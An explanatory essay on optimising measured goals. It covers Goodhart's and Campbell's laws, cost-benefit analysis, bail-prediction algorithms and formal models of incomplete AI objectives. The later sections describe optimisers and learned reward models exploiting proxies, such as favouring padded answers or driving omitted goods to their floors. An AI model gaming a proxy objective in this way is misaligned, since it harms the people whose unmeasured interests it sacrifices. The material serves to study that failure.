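# Efficiency as a target: what is lost when algorithms maximise measured goals for society and the economy

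## Efficiency, objectives and proxies

Efficiency is the relation between what a process produces and what it uses. Engineers apply the word to engines, economists to markets, and managers to offices and hospitals. As computers became cheap, organisations handed a growing share of their decisions to software that searches for the most efficient choice, such as which advertisement to show a reader, which film to recommend or whether to lend to an applicant. Such software can only maximise what its designers have expressed as a number. People also value things the designers left out, including creativity, chance and some of the imperfections of human work. Economists, philosophers, computer scientists and scholars of public administration disagree about what happens to those things when the software does its job well.

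### What an optimiser does

Optimising means picking the best option from a set. *Limits of Optimization* (Carissimo and Korecki, 2023) gives a definition broad enough to cover all the mathematical versions. In slightly simpler notation, given a set of options X and a rule f that assigns each option a number, the task is to choose an x in X such that f(x) ≥ f(y) for every y in X. The rule f is the objective function. Constraints are conditions that remove options from X before they are compared.

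For a clinic planning its weekly timetable, X contains every way of assigning patients to doctors and hours. The constraints remove timetables that put a doctor in two rooms at once or keep the building open past closing time. If f is the number of patients seen in the week, the program returns the permitted timetable with the most patients.

The choice of f matters a great deal, and the mathematics does not determine it. Carissimo and Korecki connect this to the old philosophical point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. A model of the clinic may accurately describe what would happen under each timetable, but calling one of them right requires a judgement about what the clinic is for. The definition also requires f to rank every pair of options. A manager might think two timetables are good in ways she cannot compare, and an objective function cannot represent this.

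X needs the same caution, because it is a model and somebody chose what to include in it. Carissimo and Korecki point out that a variable left out of the model is irrelevant to the optimisation, however much it matters in the world. A program must also stop after some number of steps, so an effect that would appear only later cannot count against the option that causes it. The calculation runs just as smoothly on a poor model of a social system as on a good one.

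An omitted good is something people value that does not appear in the objective function. Suppose patients like to see the same doctor each time, but f counts only patients seen. Two timetables with equal counts then score the same, even if one sends every patient to a different doctor at each visit. If switching doctors makes room for one more appointment a week, the program will switch them. If someone notices the omission, the clinic can prevent this by adding continuity of care to f or by adding a constraint that no patient changes doctor without asking to.

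### Three meanings of efficiency

Productive efficiency means getting the most counted output from a given input. If two bakeries have the same ovens, staff and flour, but one bakes 500 loaves a day and the other bakes 400 of the same quality, the second is not productively efficient because it could bake 100 more with the same resources.

Pareto efficiency, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, concerns people's welfare rather than a count of things. A state is Pareto efficient when nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. If Sam works Saturdays and would prefer Mondays, and Priya works Mondays and would prefer Saturdays, their rota is not Pareto efficient, because a swap would make both better off. After the swap it is, assuming that nobody else wants to trade. Pareto efficiency does not require fairness. If one person owns all the bread in town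 and wants to keep it, that arrangement is also Pareto efficient.

Almost every policy harms somebody, so economists comparing policies usually need a looser test. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. Suppose a bypass saves drivers time that they value at £10 million and costs the shopkeepers on the old main street £6 million. The drivers could pay the shopkeepers £6 million and still be £4 million better off, so the bypass is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement even if the shopkeepers receive nothing.

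The distinction matters for software because a program that maximises a total across many people is much closer to the Kaldor-Hicks criterion than to the Pareto criterion. A traffic system that minimises a city's total travel time will add a minute of travel time on one street to save three minutes on another, without compensating the drivers it delays.

### The clinic

Efficiency in the productive sense is a ratio, output over input, and it has no value until someone decides what to count on each side. Suppose the clinic has two doctors, with these invented figures:

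| Doctor | Patients seen per hour | Share who recover | Recoveries per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ames | 6 | 25% | 1.5 |
| Bell | 3 | 75% | 2.25 |

Ames is twice as efficient as Bell if output is measured by patients seen, but Bell is one and a half times as efficient as Ames if it is measured by patients who recover. Both calculations use the same doctors, hours and patients. A scheduling program that maximises patients seen will move work towards Ames, and as long as the shares in the table hold, each hour it moves adds three consultations and loses three quarters of a recovery. More computing power would find the best timetable for a chosen measure faster, but it would not help to decide which measure to use.

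Counting recoveries is probably an improvement, but it also has gaps. Bell's patients may have been less ill to begin with, and a doctor who keeps an incurable patient comfortable for a year produces no recoveries. The choice of input is also debatable. If it includes the hours patients spend in the queue, Ames regains some of the advantage.

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the American psychologist Donald Campbell describes research on an employment office whose managers judged staff by the number of cases they handled. Staff responded by holding quick interviews that did little for anyone. When managers judged them instead by the number of people they placed in jobs, staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed the service. The second measure was closer to the office's purpose, but it still did not account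 for who got help.

### Why designers leave a good out

Sometimes a measure leaves out something valuable because nobody thought of it. A clinic that replaces its waiting room with text-message appointments may discover only afterwards that some elderly patients came partly for the company. No one would have listed company among the clinic's outputs before the change. Carissimo and Korecki ask how anyone can find a thing without knowing that they are looking for it.

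Other goods are familiar but expensive to measure. Whether a patient is still well after five years is a definite fact, but finding it out means tracing people who have moved and persuading them to reply. Even then, the replies can mislead. Campbell describes a long-term study of a programme that prepared teenagers for university. Researchers kept in touch with participants more easily than with the comparison group, because they had more recent addresses for them and because gratitude made them more likely to reply.

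Some goods may also not be measurable at all. Patients can rate their trust in a doctor from 1 to 10, but it is unclear whether a patient who moves from 4 to 8 has twice the trust, or whether one person's 8 is the same as another's. Carissimo and Korecki distinguish quantitative descriptions, which place things on a common dimension, from qualitative ones, which give them separate dimensions that may not relate easily to each other. If trust is qualitative in that sense, a larger survey will not fix the problem.

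Asking more people before building the system helps with goods that nobody thought of, and more money helps with goods that are expensive to measure. Neither does much for goods that have no measure. In practice, these three cases are easy to confuse, and an organisation that does not want to pay to measure something may claim that it cannot be measured.

### Proxies, and the laws about them

When designers cannot measure the goal they care about, they usually measure a proxy, which is a related quantity used in its place. Patients seen per hour is a proxy for the good that a clinic does, and exam results are a proxy for learning. The use of proxies is much older than computers. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* defines a social indicator, in the strict sense, as a set of statistics that serves as "a proxy or metaphor" for something not directly measurable.

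The best-known warning about proxies came out of monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they set targets for the quantity of money. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. Britain changed its system in 1971, and the economist Charles Goodhart called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy" in a paper he reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). By 1975 many of the statistical relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust explain some of this, but it seemed remarkable that the breakdowns were often worst for the measure a country had picked as its target.

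Goodhart's law began as a remark Goodhart made at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted without giving its source, Goodhart calls the remark "a humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, and says that other people promoted it to a law.

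Campbell had reached a similar conclusion through the evaluation of social programmes. His paper dates from December 1976, but he had presented a version of it in Hungary in May 1974. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits him with noticing the problem first, independently of Goodhart. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". These are separate claims about the indicator and the activity it measures, and either could be true alone. For example, a police force that fails to record complaints corrupts its crime statistics without necessarily policing any differently.

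Campbell called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal", though some of the anecdotes are good. In Texarkana, contractors whose fees depended on disadvantaged children's gains in test scores taught the children the answers to items on the final test. A Soviet nail factory made the largest nails when planners set its target by weight and the smallest when they set it by number. In Chicago, people distrusted the voting figures despite their elaborate safeguards but trusted the census, which had few. Campbell thought this was because votes had long decided jobs, money and power, whereas until recently hardly anyone had used the census to decide anything political.

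The wording that most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not from Goodhart or Campbell. She was writing about the auditing of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), and drew on the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who had given Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996).

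Goodhart described a tendency and Campbell a matter of degree, but Strathern stated the claim without qualification. Campbell's own examples are evidence against Strathern's version. He listed the American cost-of-living index among the statistics already used to make decisions, but he thought it relatively immune to distortion, which is why he wanted researchers to study how such indicators work. So a measure can apparently become a target of sorts and remain usable.

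*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a later, more exact formulation of the law, and the most useful one for a system that optimises. In it, G(s) is how well a state of the world s meets the true goal, and M(s) is its score on the proxy. The person in charge does not know enough to act on G, so acts on M instead. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between the two collapse. This can happen through noise in the proxy, extremes outside familiar conditions, interventions that change the causal link between proxy and goal, or deliberate gaming. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the importance of the effect depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy. Optimisation pressure here means the amount of this power, or how hard and how long a system pushes on its objective. A program that rebuilds a clinic's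 timetable every night to raise the number of patients seen per hour applies far more of it than a manager who glances at that figure once a year.

### Five views and where they part

Defenders of measured optimisation hold that an explicit goal, pursued consistently and open to correction, usually serves people better than the unaided judgement it replaces. On the incomplete-objective view, the danger comes from optimising strongly for an objective that omits some of what people want. Pluralists believe that there are several basic values and that some are incommensurable, meaning they can't be measured on a common scale. Others worry that metrics change what people value. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses "value capture" for cases where a simplified metric replaces a person's or an institution's richer values. Writers who take the political view care most about who chooses the objective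 and whether the people who live under it can challenge that choice.

These views are partly compatible, and a person could hold two or three of them at once. They come apart over questions such as these:

- When a system maximises a measured goal, do the unmeasured goods actually fall, or do they often hold steady or rise with it?
- Does optimisation reduce creativity, and does it make people's choices and products more alike even where each one improves?
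- Is chance a defect that a good system removes, or do people sometimes have reason to want it?
- Does human imperfection have any value of its own, beyond what it happens to produce?
- Could a better objective, or weaker pressure on the existing one, protect what the designers left out?

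## The case for optimising measured goals

Defenders of measured optimisation often start with how organisations plan without it. The American mathematician George Dantzig spent the Second World War as a military planner, working with desk calculators, and in 1946 his colleagues challenged him to mechanise the job. In *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, Dantzig (1981) recalls that planners then had no objective function because they had no practical way to use one. There were too many possible plans to compare, so they relied on a leader to issue ground rules based on "experience" and "mature judgment", terms that Dantzig himself put in sceptical quotation marks. In an interview that Phil Tinline cites in The Ideas Letter's *The Cult of Optimization*, Dantzig called leaders' claims to have considered all the alternatives "so much garbage".

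There are 70 × 69 × 68 × … × 1 ways to assign 70 people to 70 jobs, which is more than 1 followed by a hundred zeros. Dantzig calculated that if computers had filled the Earth since the Big Bang, each checking a billion assignments a second, they would still not have checked them all.

In 1947 George Dantzig wrote the planning problem as a linear objective function with linear constraints, and devised the simplex method to solve it. Suppose a workshop can make four pieces of furniture a week but has only three table tops. A table earns £30 and a chair £20. On a graph of tables against chairs, the possible plans fill a four-sided shape, and because the objective and constraints are linear, at least one corner is a best plan. The simplex method starts at a corner and moves to a better neighbouring corner until no neighbour is better. Here it can go from making nothing (£0) to three tables (£90)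 to three tables and a chair (£110). It stops there because the next corner, four chairs, earns only £80. A foreman who followed the rule "chairs first" would have chosen that £80 plan. By 1981 standard simplex software could find the best assignment of 70 people to 70 jobs in about a second.

Dantzig also thought that ground rules tend to replace the goals they serve. He wrote that a military commander, asked for the goal, will say it is to win the war. Pressed for details, a Navy man will talk about building battleships and an Air Force general about building bombers. People then make rules for building bombers and confuse those with goals too. This is close to the problem with proxies that Goodhart and Campbell described, except that nobody has set a numerical target. If Dantzig is right, people who rely on judgement still use proxies but leave them unstated.

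Dantzig was open about the method's limits. When he first presented it to economists and statisticians, the statistician Harold Hotelling objected that the world is non-linear. The mathematician John von Neumann replied on Dantzig's behalf that people should use the method if their application satisfied its axioms, and not otherwise. Dantzig later agreed that the world is non-linear, but found that linear inequalities could approximate most of the relations that planners meet in practice.

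### What a choice gives up

The moral argument for efficiency begins with scarcity. If a hospital has one scanner and a careless timetable leaves it idle for an hour a day, somebody waits longer for a diagnosis. That patient never learns that a better timetable was possible, so such waste rarely draws complaints. Defenders conclude that indifference to efficiency harms people too, even if nobody can name them. The argument holds only if the saved hour is used for something worthwhile. If the hospital saves it by sending the radiographer home early without pay, no patient gains anything and she loses an hour's wages.

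Defenders of measured goals also argue that it is more honest to state a trade-off explicitly than to leave it implicit in a budget, because decision-makers then have to look at it. Suppose a county spends £10 million a year on each of two road-safety programmes. Barriers at junctions save 20 lives a year, or one per £500,000, and motorway lighting saves 5, or one per £2 million. If barriers would go on saving lives at the same rate, moving the lighting budget to them would save 40 lives a year instead of 25. Councillors who keep the lighting are giving up 15 lives a year for its other benefits, such as a feeling of safety on dark roads. None of them has said that this feeling is worth 15 lives, and most would be horrified to hear it put that way, but their budget has the same effect as if they had.

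The calculation depends on how many lives additional spending would save, which averages do not show. If the county has already put barriers at its worst junctions, another £10 million spent on barriers might save only 4 more lives. Keeping the lighting would then be right, since it would bring the total saved to 25 rather than 24.

The word "price" also implies more than the example proves. Councillors who never saw the figures did not weigh lives against anything, so the budget is poor evidence of what they value. The calculation does not show that lives and a feeling of safety can be measured on a common scale, and pluralists deny that they can. A defender of optimisation can accept both points and still argue that councillors should see the figures before they vote.

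### Cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis applies this reasoning to whole policies. An analyst puts a money value on everything people would gain or lose from a policy, then subtracts the losses from the gains. The policy passes if the result is positive, which is the Kaldor-Hicks test in practice.

The best-known defender of cost-benefit analysis among lawyers is Cass Sunstein, an American scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. In *The Cost-Benefit Revolution* (2018), he defends it partly as a corrective to the way people think about risk. After a vivid disaster, people demand protection from a danger that may be very small, while they ignore larger but duller ones. They also tend to forget that the protection may create new risks. An official who has to estimate the consequences is less likely to act on alarm alone, and will find it harder to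 present a favour to an interest group as a benefit to the public.

The money values for reducing risk usually come from what people would pay. If each of 10,000 people would pay £200 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they would together pay £2 million for a change that prevents one death on average. Economists call this £2 million the value of a statistical life. It adds up what people would pay to avoid small risks, and does not measure what anyone would accept in exchange for their life.

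One objection is that poor people are willing to pay less because they have less money. Suppose a city can clean the air in only one of two neighbourhoods, each with 1,000 residents, and the health benefit would be the same in either. Residents of the rich neighbourhood would pay £60 each and residents of the poor one £20. The totals are £60,000 and £20,000, so a city that maximises total willingness to pay would choose the rich neighbourhood.

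Economists can answer this with distributional weights, which multiply each group's gains and losses by a number that reflects how much a pound matters to that group. If the rich residents have four times the income of the poor ones, and the value of an extra pound falls in proportion to income, the poor neighbourhood gets a weight of 4 and wins by £80,000 to £60,000. With a weight of 2, it would still lose by £40,000 to £60,000. Weights can therefore meet the objection, but choosing them is partly a moral judgement, which the city cannot settle by surveying willingness to pay.

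Sunstein's own reply depends on who pays for the protection. If the poor residents would have to pay £60 each for clean air, for example through higher rents, imposing it on them does not help them when they would rather spend the money on food. If somebody else pays, this reasoning fails, and he accepts that a policy may help poor people even though its monetary costs exceed its monetary benefits.

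Another option is to keep the objective and add a constraint. Tinline, who is mostly critical of optimisation, points out that a government can set strict limits on inequality and accept the lost efficiency. He also thinks governments can learn from Dantzig's insistence on a clear objective.

### Objectives that people can read

People can challenge an objective more easily when it is written down. A resident who thinks a weight of 4 is too low can propose 6. A judgement is harder to contest when nobody has stated the reasons for it, and the people who make it may not describe their reasons correctly.

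*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, gives several examples of judges who appear to use simpler rules than they state. Judges say they consider many things when they set bail, but in one experiment a two-factor rule best fit the decisions of 75.5% of participants. American federal courts apply tests with up to thirteen factors to decide whether two trademarks will confuse consumers, yet only the similarity of the marks and the closeness of the goods seem to matter. If these findings are typical, some of the discretion that people want to protect from algorithms is already a simple rule that nobody outside the court can read.

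The argument works only for objectives that outsiders can inspect. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, comes with little documentation of how it works, and researchers have had to reconstruct its likely form. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) treats such opacity as a serious problem because judges cannot review a tool they do not understand. It also gives reasons for letting judges override even a rule they can understand, such as errors in the data or an unusual case.

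A written objective can also show who bears the loss from each kind of mistake. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes advising a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer approved someone who then defaulted, the company lost money. When an officer turned away someone who would have repaid, the applicant bore most of the loss, and the repayment records did not show it. A lender that has to weigh these two errors explicitly must decide how much an applicant's loss should count.

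### Bias and noise

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The book reviewed about twenty studies that compared professionals' judgement with a simple formula in forecasting, for example, who would do well in training or break parole. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all the studies. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 such comparisons in medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The two methods did about equally well in many of the studies, and the professionals were clearly better in only a small minority.

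One reason to optimise measured goals is that a formula gives the same answer every time it receives the same facts, while people often do not. *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, defines noise as unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. The book recommends measuring it with a noise audit, in which an organisation gives identical cases to many of its professionals, who judge them independently. The organisation does not need to know the right answers, because the audit measures only how far the judgements differ.

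In an audit at an insurance company, underwriters set premiums for the same customers. Executives expected two underwriters' quotes to differ by about 10% of their average, but the median difference was 55%.

The book separates noise from bias with a standard formula:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the right premium for a customer is £10,000, and half of an insurer's underwriters would quote £8,000 and the other half £12,000. The average quote is right, so the bias is zero, but every quote is wrong by £2,000 and the mean squared error is 4 million. The errors do not cancel out, because each customer gets only one quote. The insurer loses money on the policies it sells for £8,000 and loses customers when it quotes £12,000.

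The same formula shows that a consistent program can be less accurate than inconsistent people. A program that quoted £14,000 every time would have no noise, but its mean squared error would be 16 million, four times that of the underwriters. It would also make the same mistake in every office at once. Some of the variation between people may also be deliberate, as when one judge shows mercy and another does not, and an audit cannot show whether that variation is unwanted.

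### The bail study

Researchers often test these claims on bail decisions because the prediction is unusually narrow. American judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and in many places the law requires them to consider only the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a new offence. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) describes an algorithm trained on past cases to estimate this risk, and examines how its choices would have compared with those of the judges.

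The main difficulty is that outcomes exist only for defendants whom judges released. Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court if released. A judge may have jailed someone because of something she saw in the courtroom, so researchers cannot safely assume that jailed defendants resemble released ones with the same age and record. They call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour's lender had the same problem, since it had no repayment data for loans it had refused.

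Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of the problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. Courts assigned cases more or less at random, so both kinds of judge faced similar groups of defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, treat as jailed the 10 the algorithm considers riskiest, and compare the recorded outcomes of the other 80 with those of the strict judge's 80. They still have to make assumptions about the 10 people whom even the lenient judge jailed, and they tried several.

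The strict judges drew their extra detainees from across the whole range of predicted risk, not only from the riskiest defendants. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated most dangerous, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court. In simulations of a policy that no court ran, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Crime here mostly meant failing to appear in court.

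Judges might have been pursuing some goal that the algorithm ignored, such as letting people keep their jobs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the gains held up when the researchers allowed for defendants' employment and marital status. They also report that a model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did, presumably because it applied their usual reasoning without the noise in their individual decisions.

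### When judges have the score in front of them

In practice, an algorithm gives advice and the judge makes the final decision. A judge may know things that the algorithm does not, but overriding it can still make outcomes worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large American city where bail judges often overrode a risk score. To avoid confusing skill with leniency, it compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, a 15% increase. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better to choose at random.

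The remaining 10% beat the algorithm. They paid more attention to relevant facts that the score left out, such as a defendant's mental health and financial resources. Weaker judges gave too much weight to uninformative facts, including an out-of-state address. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had allegedly committed a violent crime while on release. For most of these judges, discretion mainly added errors, but forbidding overrides would also have prevented the best judges from improving on the algorithm's decisions.

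Overrides can be biased as well as inaccurate. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites evidence from Kentucky that judges were more likely to override a low-risk score when the defendant was Black. Advice can also change decisions without giving anyone better information. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, possibly because judges who follow official advice expect less blame if the defendant later commits a crime.

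A randomised trial gives less support to the algorithms. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on a defendant's age and criminal history. The judge then either released the defendant on a signature or required cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data from 1,891 cases. Seeing the score made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often but did not significantly reduce the judge's mistakes. Following the score alone would have produced more false positives, meaning cash bail for people who would have behaved well without it. Llama 3, an open language model the researchers also tried on the cases, did worse than the judge too.

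The bail study tested an algorithm that Kleinberg and colleagues built for the comparison with modern machine learning, whereas the trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for a few facts so that officials can calculate it easily. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, most tools in courts are of this older kind. A common measure of such tools is the chance that they rank a randomly chosen person who goes on to misbehave above one who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A review of six pretrial tools found values from 0.64 to 0.73. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions.

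Even untrained people can come close to an algorithm's accuracy. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in which 400 people recruited online each read 50 short descriptions of defendants and predicted who would reoffend. Their predictions were 62% accurate, against 65% for COMPAS. But they learned after each prediction whether they had been right, which judges rarely do, and people did considerably worse in studies without this feedback.

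The studies give more support to Meehl's claim about human inconsistency than to handing decisions to the tools that courts now use. They also suggest that the best arrangement depends on the task and the person. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with an algorithm that advises child-protection workers, recommends research into which decisions should go to an algorithm alone, a person alone or both.

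The Dane County analysis also puts numbers on the argument about explicit trade-offs. Ben-Michael and colleagues asked how bad an unnecessary cash bail would have to be, compared with a wrongful release, for the judge alone to be clearly better than the score alone. The answer was 1.63 times as bad when the risk was a missed court date, and 0.35 times as bad when it was a new violent crime. Someone who thinks a violent crime is ten times worse than an unnecessary cash bail would use a ratio of 0.1, where the data do not clearly favour either. The score alone was not clearly better at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

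## The incomplete-objective view

Maximising an objective can reduce the goods it leaves out, not just neglect them. The clinic's timetabling program, for example, sacrificed continuity of care whenever that made room for another appointment. People who hold the incomplete-objective view think this is normal, because most of what people value uses up time, money, space or attention, and an optimiser can raise its score by taking those resources from whatever the score leaves out. If they are right, a better optimiser with the same objective can make people worse off.

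### A model of omitted goods

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, compare designers who give AI systems incomplete objectives to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved when his food did too. In their mathematical model, people value L attributes of the world, such as income, safety and free time, and always prefer more of each. Each attribute has a minimum level, and all of them draw on a shared resource, so they cannot all increase without limit. The designers give an optimiser a proxy that counts only J of the L attributes, with J smaller than L. The optimiser then changes the world bit by bit, pushing the proxy as high as the resource allows.

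Theorem 1 concerns what happens if this process settles down. In the final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor.

Suppose the process has settled with an omitted attribute, such as free time, still above its floor. Cutting free time slightly would release some of the resource. Spending that on a counted attribute, such as income, would raise the proxy, which ignores the lost free time. A higher score is therefore still available, so the process has not settled. The argument holds whenever free time and income draw on the same limited resource, even if they do not otherwise conflict.

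Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal". If a farmer values a field of wheat at £10 and a field of flowers at £1, maximising a proxy that counts only wheat will fill all her fields with wheat, which is what she would have chosen anyway.

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which optimisation has to end badly. Pick any level of overall welfare, however low. Optimising any fixed proxy that omits something will eventually push welfare below that level if two conditions hold:

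- The possible states that are at least that good form what mathematicians call a compact set. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level.
- At least one omitted attribute has a floor so low that things become bad before the attribute reaches it.

The farmer's case fails the first condition, because every swap of flowers for wheat makes her better off, however many she has already made.

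The proof resembles the first one. Compactness guarantees that, among the acceptable states, one has the highest proxy score. From there, the optimiser can shift a little more from the omitted attribute to a counted one and reach a possible state with a higher score. The highest scores therefore lie outside the acceptable set, and an optimiser that keeps raising the score will end up there. This holds whichever attributes the designers count and whatever algorithm they use.

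Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, under some technical assumptions, the first condition holds if each extra unit of a good adds less and less welfare per unit of resource used, until it adds almost none. Such diminishing returns are a common assumption in economics and fit many cases in which people want a balance of things. The theorem establishes that the damage eventually arrives, but not how long it takes.

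### A recommender system

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Overall utility is A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, which the model represents as the constraint A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Revenue is easy to measure, but diversity is costly to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the proxy is A + B.

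Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give no starting point or floors for this example. The figures below use their formulas with an invented starting point and an invented floor of 0 for every attribute.

| Stage | A | B | C | D | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
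| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first. Cutting diversity from 7 to 6 releases 49 − 36 = 13 units of the limit, enough to raise revenue from 1 to about 3.7. By the late stage, cutting diversity from 1 to 0 releases only one unit, which raises revenue from 7 to less than 7.1. Between the last two rows, the platform loses its remaining diversity and well-being, 2 points in all, and the proxy rises by about 0.14 points. Anyone watching only the proxy would see an improvement at every stage.

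The harm from optimising the proxy depends on the floors and the starting point. If a regulator kept C and D from falling below 4, the same program would stop at a utility of about 19.7, almost the best possible. A platform that started at (3, 3, 3, 3), with much of its capacity unused, would begin with a utility of 12 and end at 14.1. Stopping when utility reached 20 would have been better, but optimising the incomplete proxy would still have been better than doing nothing.

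### A worker with two tasks

Economists had found a similar problem with human workers three decades earlier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered an employee who divides her effort among several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. One of their examples was the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores.

A teacher on a fixed salary might be willing to work 40 hours a week and not mind how she divides them. Her head teacher asks her to spend 20 hours on tested material and 20 on encouraging curiosity, which the tests do not measure. If the value of her week is the product of the hours spent on each, it is 20 × 20 = 400. The school then introduces a bonus for test scores. Every hour she spends on curiosity now costs her money, so she moves all her time to the tests. Even if the bonus persuades her to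 work 50 hours, the value of her week is 50 × 0 = 0.

Holmström and Milgrom showed that in cases like this the best bonus for the measured task is no bonus, even though a strong one makes the employee work harder. The result depends on the unmeasured task being essential. If the value of the teacher's week were the sum of the two numbers, the bonus would raise it from 40 to 50, and the school should pay it.

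The comparison with software is imperfect because people have motives besides pay. A teacher who enjoys her pupils' questions will probably keep some time for them whatever the bonus. A program gives no weight to a good that its objective omits, so in this respect it resembles the employee in the model more than real employees do.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Competition for resources explains only some failures of proxies. Manheim and Garrabrant's four versions of Goodhart's law have different causes and require different precautions.

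*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when the proxy is the goal plus some noise. Choosing the highest scorers partly means choosing the luckiest, so they turn out less good than they looked. If the proxy and the goal are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.7, a candidate who scores 3 standard deviations above average on the proxy will on average be 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 above average on the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The remedy is to discount high scores. Under these assumptions the effect is disappointing but not harmful, since a candidate who scores 4 can still expect 2.8 on the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that noise of this kind alone can never make the goal fall as the proxy rises.

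*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to conditions in which the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues imagine a model that learns to grade answers from examples in which the longer answer was always better. It will keep giving longer answers higher grades even when extra length no longer helps. Discounting does not solve this, because nobody has data from the extreme conditions to set the size of the discount.

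*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. If informative answers tend to be long, length will predict quality, but padding a poor answer will not improve it. This failure can occur even at ordinary lengths.

*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when somebody games the proxy on purpose, like the contractors in Texarkana who taught children the answers to the test.

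Omitting goods from an objective often causes problems through the extremal mechanism, and Gao and colleagues note that this mechanism resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement rise from 2 to 10 while utility rises from 16 to 20. A designer with data only from that period would find that the proxy tracked utility closely, would see no sign that utility was about to fall, and could reasonably decide to optimise the proxy further.

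### When errors are extreme

The harm a noisy proxy does depends heavily on how often it is wildly wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error, and ask what happens to G as someone selects options with ever higher M. The answer depends on the tails of the distributions of G and ξ, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. Tails are thin for adult height, where nobody is twice as tall as average, and thick for personal wealth, where some people have thousands of times the average.

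El-Mhamdi and Hoang first assume that the error does not depend on the value of the goal. If the goal and the error both follow normal distributions, which have thin tails, selecting harder keeps improving the goal. The proxy becomes less informative about the differences between the remaining candidates, but only extremely slowly. If the goal has a maximum and the errors follow an exponential distribution, whose tail is somewhat thicker, the goal improves for a while and then levels off. They call this weak Goodhart, because further optimisation is useless. If the errors follow a power law, with a much thicker tail, the goal rises and then falls sharply. They call this strong Goodhart, because further optimisation is harmful.

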